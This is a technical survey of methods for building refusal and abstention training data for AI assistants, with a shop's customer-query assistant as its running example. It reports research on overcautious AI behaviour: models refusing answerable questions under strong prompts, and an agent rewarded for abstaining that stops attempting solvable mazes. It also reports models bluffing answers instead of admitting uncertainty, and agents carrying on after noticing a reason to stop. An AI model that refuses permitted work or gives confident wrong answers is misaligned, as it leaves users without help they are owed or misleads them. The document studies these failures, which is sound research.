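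### Out-of-scope requests in CLINC150

A second early dataset, CLINC150, is closer to what a shop's assistant handles. Many assistants sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or sending a text, and then run the matching function. A request that fits none of the intents is out of scope, and the assistant should give a capability refusal. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 that were out of scope.

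Some of the out-of-scope requests were mistakes by crowdworkers who tried to write a request for one of the intents but produced something that matched none of them. The rest came from prompts based on topics that the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. To keep the requests varied, the researchers took no more than four from each prompt. The out-of-scope requests look much like ordinary ones. For example, "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, although the assistant supports sending a text to mom.

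Only about 69% of the requests from these prompts were out of scope. With 150 intents, it is easy to mistakenly suggest something the assistant can do, and the researchers say that checking the requests took expert knowledge of the whole list. A shop would have the same problem, because outsiders can write plausible merchant requests, but someone who knows the database has to decide which ones are impossible.

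Larson and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the out-of-scope requests for testing and 100 for tuning, which left only 100 for training. They put all the requests from the same prompt in the same split, so a model couldn't do well on the test by recognising near-copies of its training examples.

With those 100 training examples, a classifier based on BERT chose the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope requests but detected only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. Adding 150 more out-of-scope examples raised this recall to 59.2% and barely changed in-scope accuracy, which was 96.7%. Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, improved from 45.3% to 66.0%, the highest recall of any system. Out-of-scope requests still made up less than 2% of the training data (250 against 15,000). A few hundred good examples were therefore worth collecting, although every system still missed at least a third of out-of-scope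 requests.

Most classifiers also caught more out-of-scope requests when the researchers halved the number of in-scope training examples and kept the same 100 out-of-scope ones, although the gain for BERT was tiny (40.3% to 40.9%). The share of refusals in the training data therefore seems to affect the result, as well as their number.

As an easy way to get more negative examples, the researchers also added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 out-of-scope requests and trained systems to decide first whether a request was in scope. With BERT, this gave a recall of 40.4%, compared with 59.2% when BERT was trained with the 250 hand-collected requests as one more intent. The two systems also differed in design, so the Wikipedia sentences may not be the only cause of the lower recall. But encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so they probably teach a model little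 about the requests that are hard to classify.

Researchers still use CLINC150. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses it as one of three test sets, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses its 1,000 out-of-scope test requests to check whether a system can recognize when none of its categories fits. *Agentic Clustering* also notes that two earlier papers discarded those requests before testing, much as a success filter removes out-of-scope requests from a log.

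### Generating examples from a list of categories

A language model can write requests far faster than crowdworkers, as long as its prompt specifies what kind of request to write. Von Recum and colleagues used their taxonomy to specify the requests. They had divided its 16 broad categories into 992 narrower scenarios, arranged as a tree in which each scenario descends from "cannot" or "should not".

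They generated data for 13 of the categories. One category they left out covers refusals based on a developer's own instructions. They omitted it because a developer could forbid anything, so the category gave the generator too little information. It is one of the most important categories for many products, and each developer would have to create examples for it from their own rules.

The algorithm allots 8,000 requests to each category and divides them as evenly as possible among its scenarios. In a category with 60 scenarios, each would get 133 requests, and the first 20 would get one more. For each scenario, the algorithm gives the language model the full path and some earlier examples, and the model writes the requests. It then writes a matching refusal for each request in a similar way. The 13 categories yield 104,000 pairs in total.

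The last step multiplies these pairs by rewriting them. The 14 ways to vary a request include making it longer or shorter, adding spelling mistakes or slang, using euphemisms, moving the scene to another country and turning the request into a conversation with several turns. The five ways to vary a refusal are to paraphrase it, soften it, shorten it, expand it or make it more sympathetic. The researchers combined every request variation with every refusal variation, except a shortened request with an expanded refusal. That leaves 69 combinations for each of the 104,000 pairs, or about 7.2 million examples.

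A developer could apply the same method to the shop's assistant. Under "the shop lacks the data", the scenarios might include customers' occupations, pets and hobbies. A request for customers who own a dog could be written as "need a list of dog ppl for a promo" or as a polite paragraph about a new range of dog leads. In every version, the assistant would refuse and explain that the shop has no record of customers' pets.

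Von Recum and colleagues built the data to train a classifier that identifies the reason for a refusal, and tested the classifier on real refusals that four people had labelled. It matched the majority label 52.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% for Mistral Large, the best general language model they tried, and 7.7% for random guessing. The synthetic examples were evidently realistic enough to help classify real refusals. But the researchers didn't train an assistant on them, so the result isn't evidence that a model trained this way would refuse the right requests.

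The choice of model made a large difference. A second classifier, which used BERT, matched the majority only 37.0% of the time after training on synthetic data. It also applied the label for facts missing from a model's training data far too often. The researchers suspect that the generated examples for that label were too generic.

### Generating examples from a written policy

A developer who already has written rules can generate refusals from those instead. IBM's *Safety Refusal*, a guide to one of the company's data-generation tools, explains how to do this for harmful requests, using rules written as a risk policy. The policy's entry on software exploits, for example, describes the risk and lists what a reply may contain, such as general advice about changing passwords, and what it may not, such as working attack code.

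The developer also supplies some seed examples, each of which has a request and a response. From there the tool works in five stages:

1. A language model sees a few of the seeds and writes new harmful requests that match the policy.
2. A filter removes requests that are too similar to ones it has already accepted.
3. Granite Guardian, an IBM model that judges whether text is harmful, checks the remaining requests against the policy. Only those it rates as harmful go forward.
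4. The language model writes a refusal for each request, with the policy's lists of permitted and forbidden content in its prompt.
5. Granite Guardian checks the refusals and keeps only the safe ones.

The last check is useful because a model can decline to write a phishing email and then explain in detail what makes one convincing.

| | von Recum and colleagues | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | a tree of categories and scenarios | a risk policy and seed examples |
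| **Number of examples** | 8,000 per category | chosen by the developer |
| **Checks on the generated text** | none described | one for duplicates, two for harmfulness |
| **Main source of variety** | 992 scenarios and 69 combinations of rewrites | new requests modelled on the seeds |
| **Purpose** | training a classifier of refusal reasons | training a model to refuse |

IBM's checks are the bigger advantage, because a language model often fails to write what the prompt asked for, and without a filter these failures go straight into the training data. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) asked GPT-4 to negate a question about whether Delta restricts carry-on bags. GPT-4 wrote a question about whether there were *no* restrictions, which any system that could answer the original could also answer. A refusal dataset that labelled the new question "unanswerable" would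 have been wrong. GPT-4 could not reliably alter the requests until it was given a few negated intents written by hand.

IBM's filter, Granite Guardian, can't catch this kind of mistake for a shop because it checks whether a request is harmful, and "customers who are doctors" is harmless. A developer generating capability refusals would need a different check, such as comparing the data each request needs with a list of what the shop stores.

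IBM says the third stage is meant to ensure that the requests really break the policy and aren't borderline cases. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes requests near the boundary, which SQuAD 2.0 and CLINC150 both suggest are the most important ones to train on. A model trained only on blatant requests for phishing emails may miss a subtler one, or start refusing anything that mentions phishing. The developer would have to add borderline requests separately, along with contrast examples, which are similar requests that the model should carry out.

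The guide explains how to run the tool, which supports the claim that a developer can turn a policy into refusal data with little manual work. It gives no results for a model trained on the tool's output, so it does not show how well the data works.

### Where generation goes wrong

Many language models will refuse to write harmful requests. Von Recum and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they tried OpenAI's o1 as a classifier, and it often refused even to label refusals that other models had written. One way around the problem is to use a model without safety training. AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions and texts, was built by giving some hand-written examples to an "uncensored" version of the Vicuna chatbot and having it write the rest.

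If a developer uses an ordinary model to write the requests and retries whenever it refuses, the dataset will probably contain many mild requests and few of the most harmful ones. Counting the requests generated in each category would at least reveal the gap. Capability refusals seldom have this problem, since a model is unlikely to refuse to write a request for a list of dog owners.

Repetition is harder to avoid. Von Recum and colleagues say that language models tend strongly to produce correct grammar and punctuation, while real users make many kinds of mistakes, and that their 14 rewrites didn't fully make up for this. The rewrites also make the dataset seem more varied than it is, because the 7.2 million examples contain only 104,000 different requests. If some versions of a request go into the training data and others into the test, the model can score well by memorising the original,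 so Larson and colleagues' precaution of keeping related requests together applies here too.

IBM's duplicate filter catches only requests that share most of their wording. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts have in common in the same order, with a threshold of 0.7. For example, changing "bank" to "courier" in "write a phishing email pretending to be from a bank asking for login credentials" leaves 13 of the 14 words matching in order, so the new request scores about 0.93 and the filter removes it. A request to "draft a message that looks like it came from someone's bank so they hand over their password" asks for the same thing as the original but scores only about 0.19 and passes. The filter also compares only requests, so every refusal could start with the same apology.

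Equal quotas create a different problem, because real requests aren't spread evenly. Suppose a shop's impossible requests have four causes, which account for 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of them. A synthetic set of 1,000 examples with equal quotas has 250 for each cause. If a vague request fits the most common cause and the rarest equally well, the common one is 35 times as likely to be right in real use, but the two are equally likely in the training data. The model will therefore give the rare explanation too often. Von Recum and colleagues list the mismatch between balanced synthetic data and skewed real data as a limitation of their work.

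Matching the real frequencies isn't ideal either. The public refusals that von Recum and colleagues collected included no requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a dataset with the same proportions would have none. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum number of examples for refusal reasons that are rare but serious, and to base the other quotas on the raw log. This still requires knowing what users ask for, which the developer of a new product has to guess.

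Expansion also multiplies any errors in the seed set. Suppose 7% of 600 seed refusals are for questions that can be answered, the same rate that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in their sample. If a developer rewrites every seed in 69 ways, the 42 bad seeds will produce 2,898 bad examples. The error rate is still 7%, but each mistake now appears in 69 different wordings, which makes the model much more likely to learn it as a rule. Shopify warns of the same danger when language models label data instead of writing it, because they inherit the errors and biases of the seeds that guide them.

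It makes sense, then, to spend most of the checking effort on the seeds and the policy, where one correction can prevent dozens of bad examples. Correct examples can also go out of date when the shop starts storing new data or changes its rules. IBM's tool saves the policy version with each example, so a developer who changes the rules can find and regenerate the examples based on the old ones.

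## Changing answerable requests so that they cannot be answered

Labelling by hand is slow because someone has to decide whether the system can carry out each request. A developer can avoid much of this work by taking a request with a known good answer and removing something the answer depends on, so that the correct label becomes a refusal. This also makes a log of successes useful for building refusal data, because every success is a possible starting point.

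Suppose the shop assistant's log has a correct query for "customers in Toronto who spent over $500". A developer could change the example in three ways:

| Change | New request | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the city field from the list of data the shop stores | the same | refuse, because the shop has no record of cities |
| Omit a required value | "customers in Toronto who spent a lot" | ask how much counts as a lot |
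| Ask for a related attribute that the shop lacks | "customers born in Toronto who spent over $500" | refuse, because the shop has no record of birthplaces |

When the change omits a value, the correct response is a clarifying question, which the model also needs to learn to ask. In all three cases, the original request can stay in the training data as a contrast example.

Deleting a field works only if the model receives the list of fields with every request. Otherwise the training data would contain the same request twice, once with a query and once with a refusal, with nothing to explain the difference. When the list is included, the pair teaches the model to check it, which should also help when the shop adds or drops a field. Changing the request to ask for a related attribute works without the list, but someone has to confirm that the shop lacks that attribute.

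### When2Call

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a test and a training set this way for models that use software tools. The model receives a question and a description of any tools it can use. It can answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it cannot answer. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

The questions come from existing tool-calling datasets, which supply the correct tool call for each. In the first step, an open language model called Mixtral 8x22B discards questions that a well-informed model could answer from memory or with a calculator. The rest need something like live information or access to a database. In the second step, each remaining question leads to as many as three examples:

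- **Tool call:** the question stays as it is, and the known tool call is the correct response.
- **Follow-up question:** a program picks one value that the tool requires, and Mixtral rewrites the question without it. The researchers did this only for tools that require at least two values. Dropping the only one would leave an empty request such as "What is the current stock price?"
- **Unable to answer:** Mixtral reads the tool's description and writes a related question that the tool cannot answer. For example, the tool might retrieve student records when the user wants grades.

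Strictly speaking, the refusal questions are new questions, because Mixtral's prompt for them contains the tool's description but not the original question. Their labels therefore depend on Mixtral correctly identifying what the tool can't do, which makes them less certain than the labels of the follow-up questions.

The supervised training set has 6,000 examples, 2,000 for each of the three correct responses. Mixtral also wrote wrong responses to each question, which the researchers paired with correct ones to make 10,500 preference examples. The correct response is a tool call in 4,500 of these, and each of the other two responses is correct in 3,000. The researchers included more tool calls to keep the model from becoming too cautious.

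Ross and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimate that 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers are sound. An appendix gives 82% for the questions, but that figure seems to cover only the refusal questions, since the appendix's checklist records faults in 9 of 50 refusal questions and in none of 50 follow-up questions. The 82% is more relevant for anyone building refusal data. The faults were fairly mild, though, and the provided tool could not answer any of the nine faulty questions.

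The researchers trained two small NVIDIA models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with versions trained only on existing tool-calling data. Tool hallucination here means choosing a tool call when no tools are available. Tool-calling accuracy is measured on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether a model calls the right tool with the right values.

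| Model and training | Tool hallucination | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **4B, existing data only** | 16% | 57.9% |
| **4B, supervised on When2Call** | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| **4B, preference training on When2Call** | 1.9% | 54.0% |
| **8B, existing data only** | 19% | 62.2% |
| **8B, supervised on When2Call** | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| **8B, preference training on When2Call** | 1.2% | 62.5% |

Supervised and preference training both greatly reduced tool hallucination, and preference training reduced accuracy less. It appears not to have reduced the 8B model's accuracy at all, but the detailed results on When2Call are less favourable. The 8B model's refusal recall rose from 17% with existing data to 40% with supervised training and 66% with preference training. However, of 1,295 questions that needed a tool call, the model wrongly refused 7 with existing data, 9 with supervised training and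 138, or almost 11%, with preference training.

The test may exaggerate this problem. It records which of four prewritten responses the model assigns the highest probability, and the wording of those responses affects the results of models trained on similar responses. When the models wrote their own responses to a smaller sample and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, the preference-trained 8B model's overall score was 66.1, compared with 52.4 on the prewritten responses.

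Supervised training gave the best overall results with two tool-call examples for every example of a refusal or follow-up question. The 6,000 examples alone have the opposite ratio, so the researchers had to add other tool-calling data.

Ross and colleagues got poor results from an easier way to make negative examples, which was to attach randomly chosen, unrelated tools to ordinary instructions from the training data. The 4B model did better on When2Call but called tools too rarely on BFCL. They don't test why, but a likely reason is that these examples teach nothing about which tools fit which requests. They only show the model a list of tools and a response that ignores it, and the model can fit them most easily by calling tools less often in general.

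### Databases and documents

Shopify's customer-list skill writes database queries, so the closest research is on database questions. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) started with two public collections of questions paired with correct queries in SQL, the standard database language. They had GPT-5.1 introduce one specific flaw into each question, such as a contradiction or a concept that the database doesn't cover. In one category, they instead edited the database description to leave out tables or columns the query needed. The final test has 1,800 flawed questions, each paired with its original.

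Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more than half of the 15,192 edited questions, and human reviewers rejected about two-thirds of the rest, which left 2,248. The examples with missing tables or columns didn't go through this filter.

The 16 models tested included several released in the past few months. With ordinary instructions, they noticed 32% of the flaws on average and wrote a query for almost every sound question. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed 49%. In the failures analysed, the usual cause was an unsupported assumption by the model. For example, a model asked about "person with id 5" might search for an actor with that number because the database has a table of actors.

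A warning in the prompt helped, but only up to a point:

| Prompt | Flaws noticed | Sound questions that got a query |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| **The question may contain errors** | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| **The question is flawed** | 93.1% | 52.3% |

The strongest prompt made the models refuse many answerable questions because it falsely described those questions as flawed. With the milder warning, the models detected 92% of questions that contradicted the database's structure but only 59% of those that relied on missing tables or columns. The second kind is closer to "customers who are doctors", where nothing in the request looks wrong.

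A developer without a collection of answered questions can start from the database description. *Query Carefully* (2025) describes 80 unanswerable questions about a biomedical database. GPT-4o drafted the questions from the database's structure, and the researchers selected them by hand. They cover eight categories, including missing columns. The set is too small for much training but could seed a larger one.

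A developer can make a question about a document unanswerable by changing either the question or the document. The training data for *InSight-doc* (2026), a system that answers questions about long documents, includes edited questions. GPT-5-nano received a question, its answer and the relevant pages, then made a small edit to the question so that the document no longer supported an answer. A second check removed edited questions that were ambiguous, badly formed, still answerable from the document, or answerable from outside knowledge.

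*NeoQA* (2025) uses both approaches with invented news stories. Some questions are unanswerable because the model doesn't receive the article with the necessary facts. Others contain a false assumption or ask for a detail that no article gives. Because the events are fictional, a model can't answer from memory when the evidence is missing.

### When another route to the answer survives

Removing a fact makes a question unanswerable only if the model has no other way to answer it. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) defines answerability formally for questions that require facts from several documents. For a question *q*, let *E*(*q*) be the smallest set of facts needed to answer it and *K*(*q*) the material the model receives. The question is answerable if *E*(*q*) ⊆ *K*(*q*), so removing any fact in *E*(*q*) from the material should change the correct response to "I don't know".

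This assumes that only one set of facts leads to the answer, which Gui and colleagues say is how such datasets are designed. But they used the MuSiQue dataset, and *SELD* (2026) found that models could often answer its questions without the evidence. If a model had answered a question correctly with the full text, it gave the same answer to the supposedly unanswerable version 18% to 22% of the time. The model may have remembered the answer or guessed. It may also have found the answer elsewhere in the text, which would make the "unanswerable" label wrong.

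More generally, suppose that any one of the sets *E*₁, *E*₂, … *Eₙ* is enough to answer a request. Removing a set of facts *R* makes the request impossible to answer only if *R* includes at least one fact from every *Eᵢ*. In the shop, deleting the city field doesn't make "customers in Toronto" impossible if the shop also stores postal codes, because Toronto's all begin with M. The developer would have to delete both fields for a refusal to be correct. A model trained to refuse with only the city field deleted would learn to refuse when it could have used the postal code.

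In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to look for every way to solve each task. They gave three models the same solvable tasks, recorded which tools each used, and then removed the tools that all the successful attempts had in common. This blocks every solution the models found, though there may be others. Two annotators checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of these were impossible. The rest could still be solved with another tool.

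Nine models then had to judge whether each impossible task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with 73.9%. Splitting the work between a model that plans and a model that acts reduced the rate to 2.6% for the best pair. This result covers only impossible tasks, so the planner may also have stopped too readily on possible ones.

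A model may also be able to answer from memory when it lacks the necessary tools. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which, according to their analysis, a model had succeeded without those tools. In 91, the model answered without calling a required tool. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public datasets. But the reported number of successes for each model equals the number of tasks it wrongly continued, so it is unclear how many of the answers were correct.

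Another safeguard is to have a language model try to prove the label wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentAbstain* for 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an AI agent (a model that takes actions with tools) should act in one version and decline in the other, and the versions differ by one change to the request, the tools or the environment. For each version the agent should decline, a model from a different family searched for a reason why acting would be right. Three people reviewed 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed.

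An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some tasks involve missing tools, while others involve conflicting evidence or risks that appear only after the agent has started. Developers have since released stronger models, but the *PremiseSQL* results suggest that the weakness persists.

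### Mismatches that are too easy

A correctly labelled example can still teach a model very little. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave five small models requests paired with random tools, and the models called the wrong tool at most 0.16% of the time. The error rate rose to as much as 41.9% when the tools did the wrong job but needed the same kinds of information. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation shop, but the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. When the researchers added more details that fitted the wrong tool, the error rate reached 90.4%.

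To test whether the matching details caused the errors, the researchers replaced one of the tool's inputs with something the request didn't mention. Wrong calls fell by 58% for one model and 83% for another, even though the tool was no more useful than before. The models had evidently relied heavily on whether they could fill in the tool's inputs when deciding whether to call it.

The shop assistant could make the same mistake with "suppliers in Toronto we paid over $500", because a customer query also accepts a city and an amount. A request for tomorrow's weather would be a much less useful training example because it is too easy, much like Rajpurkar and colleagues' mismatched paragraphs.

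Standard tests vary in difficulty too. Ross and colleagues say that the tools in BFCL's section on irrelevant tools often have little to do with the question. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models still avoided calling a tool in that section an average of only 80.2% of the time, with error rates for open models reaching 37.5%. Random pairings can therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be on a standard test, let alone with real users.

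Automatic editing can also produce questions that are too obviously broken. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) compared two models that altered maths problems to make them unanswerable. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and accepted 86.9% of o3-mini's changes but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Many of GPT-4o's edited problems were either still answerable or trivially broken. These faults need different checks, because a solver can find the problems that are still answerable, but it would correctly reject the trivially broken ones as unanswerable, so they would pass the same check.

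### Cues left by the edit

If altered requests look different from ordinary ones, a model can learn to spot the alteration without learning why it should refuse. When2Call has several possible cues of this kind. In the test set, people wrote the questions that need a tool call, while Mixtral wrote all the refusal questions. Mixtral's prompt required a single sentence of no more than 30 words with a question mark, so a model might associate short, neat questions with refusing. Four of the 50 refusal questions in the quality check also used "the" to refer to something the user had never mentioned.

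Removing the evidence instead of changing the request avoids cues in the request, but the remaining evidence may look strange. In one test, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) hid half of the pages needed for an answer and cut the others in half. In another, it corrupted most of the numbers and deleted random words. These are reasonable tests of whether a model admits that it can't read a document, but as training data they could teach a model to refuse whenever a page looks damaged and to answer whenever it looks clean.

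Editing answerable examples too is a good control. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) compares documents that lack the evidence with paraphrased documents and with documents that have an irrelevant addition of matching length. If a model also refuses the paraphrased version, it is probably reacting to the editing. For the shop assistant, a developer could delete an irrelevant field, such as the customer's phone number, from some examples and keep the correct query. The model then couldn't learn to refuse just because the list of fields is shorter.

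*MIRAGE* (2026) constructs its questions more carefully. Its 100 unanswerable questions have the same topics and response formats as 100 answerable ones, and annotations record whether a filename, template or choice of words might give the answer away. The researchers wrote these questions by hand, which would be expensive for a large training set.

A quicker check is to train a simple classifier to predict the label from the request alone, without the list of fields. If every request appears once with the field it needs and once without, the classifier can do no better than chance. It can legitimately do better on requests for related attributes, because the shop never stores birthplaces, so the word "born" is a real reason to refuse. But if the classifier relies on question marks or sentence length, the developer should have the same language model rewrite the answerable requests too, so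 that both kinds share its style.

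## Using the model's own failures as refusal examples

Developers can edit a request so that no model can answer it, but many requests have a right answer that a particular model usually misses. For example, the shop has the data to find customers who reordered within thirty days, but the assistant may write that query correctly only three times in ten. A developer can't tell this from the request or the database, and has to test the model on questions with known answers. The developer can then turn the questions it usually gets wrong into examples where the model declines to answer.

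### Labels from repeated sampling

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the developer samples *N* answers and calculates the share that are right:

μ = (number of correct answers) / *N*.

If μ is below a threshold, such as 0.5, the developer replaces the answer in the training data with "I don't know", and otherwise keeps the known answer. For the thirty-day request, the developer would run ten sampled queries and compare each list of customers with the correct one. If three match, μ is 0.3, so the model should learn to abstain.

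The best-known early version of the method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), sampled only one answer per question. It had a model answer every question in the training set and sorted the questions by whether the answer was right. The main version kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The model was therefore trained to give the correct answers to questions it had missed, but also to say it was unsure of them.

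One sample is a noisy measure. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a single answer produces the wrong label 30% of the time. With ten answers and a threshold of 0.5, the error rate falls to about 5%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that used ten samples per question to measure consistency instead of correctness. They calculated the entropy of the answers, *u* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the share of samples that gave answer *a*. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of 2.3. They labeled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". This version was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in 8 of 12 comparisons, and it can label questions without using the correct answers. But if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0 and the method labels the question "sure".

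On three sets of questions that have no proper answer, such as questions with false premises, models trained with R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined at most 35% of the time, even though the prompt permitted refusal. The models should decline every question in these sets, so the results show high recall but don't measure the false-refusal rate.

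That rate can be high. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that training on correctness labels reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%, a loss of more than a third of the model's correct answers. One cause they identify is that very similar questions can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If μ is 0.4 for one question and 0.6 for another that the model can barely distinguish from it, training pushes the model to abstain from the first and answer the second, and it may end up abstaining from both.

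Their solution is to keep only the clearer cases. They also measure how similar the sampled answers are to each other, then choose the most consistent questions above the threshold and the least consistent ones below it. This reduces the conflict, but it leaves out questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, which are probably the hardest errors for a user to notice. *GRAIT* (2025) instead selects examples by using the model's gradients (the weight changes that each example would cause) to estimate how much an abstention example would reduce errors and how much it would increase false refusals.

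This kind of training works less well on some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors about unfamiliar subjects from errors that draw on what the model knows about a subject, such as giving the city most closely linked to a person as their birthplace. Models learned to refuse questions that led to the first kind of error fairly consistently, but refused only 33% of test questions that led to the second. The researchers attribute this to the second kind having no common pattern in the model's internal activations for training to use.

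A model can also learn to abstain for the wrong reason. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) fine-tuned models to abstain from some questions about a scene, and the models scored well. But shuffling or removing the images hardly changed their scores, and a simple classifier given only the words did just as well. High recall on questions like those in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own ability.

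### Why the labels go out of date

An abstention label describes only one model version, unlike a capability refusal. If a better model can write the thirty-day query nine times out of ten, training it on the old label teaches it to refuse a request it can handle.

Fine-tuning alone can make the refusal labels wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and consistently, which should have taught it few new facts. Yet among multiple-choice questions where the model had given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69% after training. Not all of these questions will have crossed the threshold, but training on a fixed set of labels would still teach the model to abstain from any that did.

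To address this, they measure the model's accuracy, fine-tune a copy on questions the model already knows, and measure the copy's accuracy. They remove the questions on which the copy improved from the abstention set, then train the original model on what remains. This predicts the effects of one round of training, but a developer who switches to a new model has to repeat the process. With ten samples for each of 10,000 questions, that means generating and checking 100,000 answers.

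If the system looks up documents before answering, the labels also depend on those documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to such systems and makes refusal the target when the model can't answer correctly even with its documents. A change to the search index could make those labels wrong even if the model stays the same.

Son and colleagues, who compared abstentions with safety refusals, also found that the order of training matters. They taught abstention with Zhu and colleagues' method and safety refusals with a separate dataset. Training on abstention first preserved the models' general ability. When safety training came first, the models still refused harmful requests but got many more factual questions wrong.

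### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because the model keeps producing new answers during training and receives a reward for each. Suppose a correct answer receives 1, an abstention *c* and a wrong answer 0, with *c* between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering receives *p* on average, so it is better than abstaining only if *p* > *c*. As the model improves, *p* rises and the best choice changes with it, so nobody has to relabel the examples.

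The developer can set *c* according to how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither, the model should answer only when *p* > λ / (1 + λ). For example, if a wrong customer list harms a merchant four times as much as a right one helps, *c* is 0.8.

Most training on maths and code rewards only correct answers, which in effect sets *c* to 0, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a way to predict whether training on a given reward will lead a model to bluff, and a training schedule that prevents bluffing. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school maths, so the check may not work for larger models or open-ended requests.

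### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench*, which tested models at different stages of training, shows the effect of rewarding only correct answers. Its 20 datasets include 17 selected from 82 existing ones and three made from standard maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. Together they contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones, and cover six reasons to abstain: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the facts may have changed, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context is incomplete, or the user's intention is unclear.

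A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. It counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions, which makes the test fairly lenient. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same recall, so making a model larger did little to help.

To separate the effects of each training stage, the researchers used Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention for most of the six reasons. The exception was incomplete context, where recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data had few such questions. Reinforcement learning with a verifier then reduced abstention.

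Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. They also abstained less on maths, the subject they were trained on most. Raising one model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate but left abstention the same or worse. More reasoning had mixed effects for OpenAI's o1.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on maths problems that had no solution. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so only 17% to 54% of the time. They often expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer anyway. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem couldn't be solved, the models could often explain correctly. The researchers then monitored each model's activations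 for signs that it had recognised a problem as unsolvable, and prompted it to abstain when those signs appeared. This raised abstention rates to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Newer models still answer when they should abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning versions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which pairs 6,069 robot instructions with images, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

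Results for agents are better but uneven. In one part of *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues tested agents on tasks where the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.4% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 67.7% and Kimi K2.5 in 48.5%. In most of each model's failures, the agent came across the reason to stop but carried on.

### Why rewarding abstention can go wrong

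Setting *c* above 0 to fix this can produce a model that abstains from everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, demonstrated this with mazes that all had solutions. An agent earned 1 for solving a maze within 50 steps, *c* for walking down a clear passage to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time.

With *c* at 0.4, two common training methods taught the agent within a few updates to choose the safe square every time. The agent initially solved about a fifth of the mazes, so at first the safe square was worth more than attempting one. It could have learned to solve many more, but it had stopped attempting them. The result was sensitive to *c*. At 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards it stopped attempting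 the mazes.

Both methods are policy gradients, which adjust a model's weights to raise its average reward. Let *p*_S, *p*_A and *p*_E be the probabilities of success, abstention and error. The average reward is

*p*_S + *c* *p*_A.

Let *g*_S be the direction in which to change the weights to make success more likely, and *g*_E the direction for errors. The gradient of the average reward is then

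(1 − *c*) *p*_S *g*_S − *c* *p*_E *g*_E.

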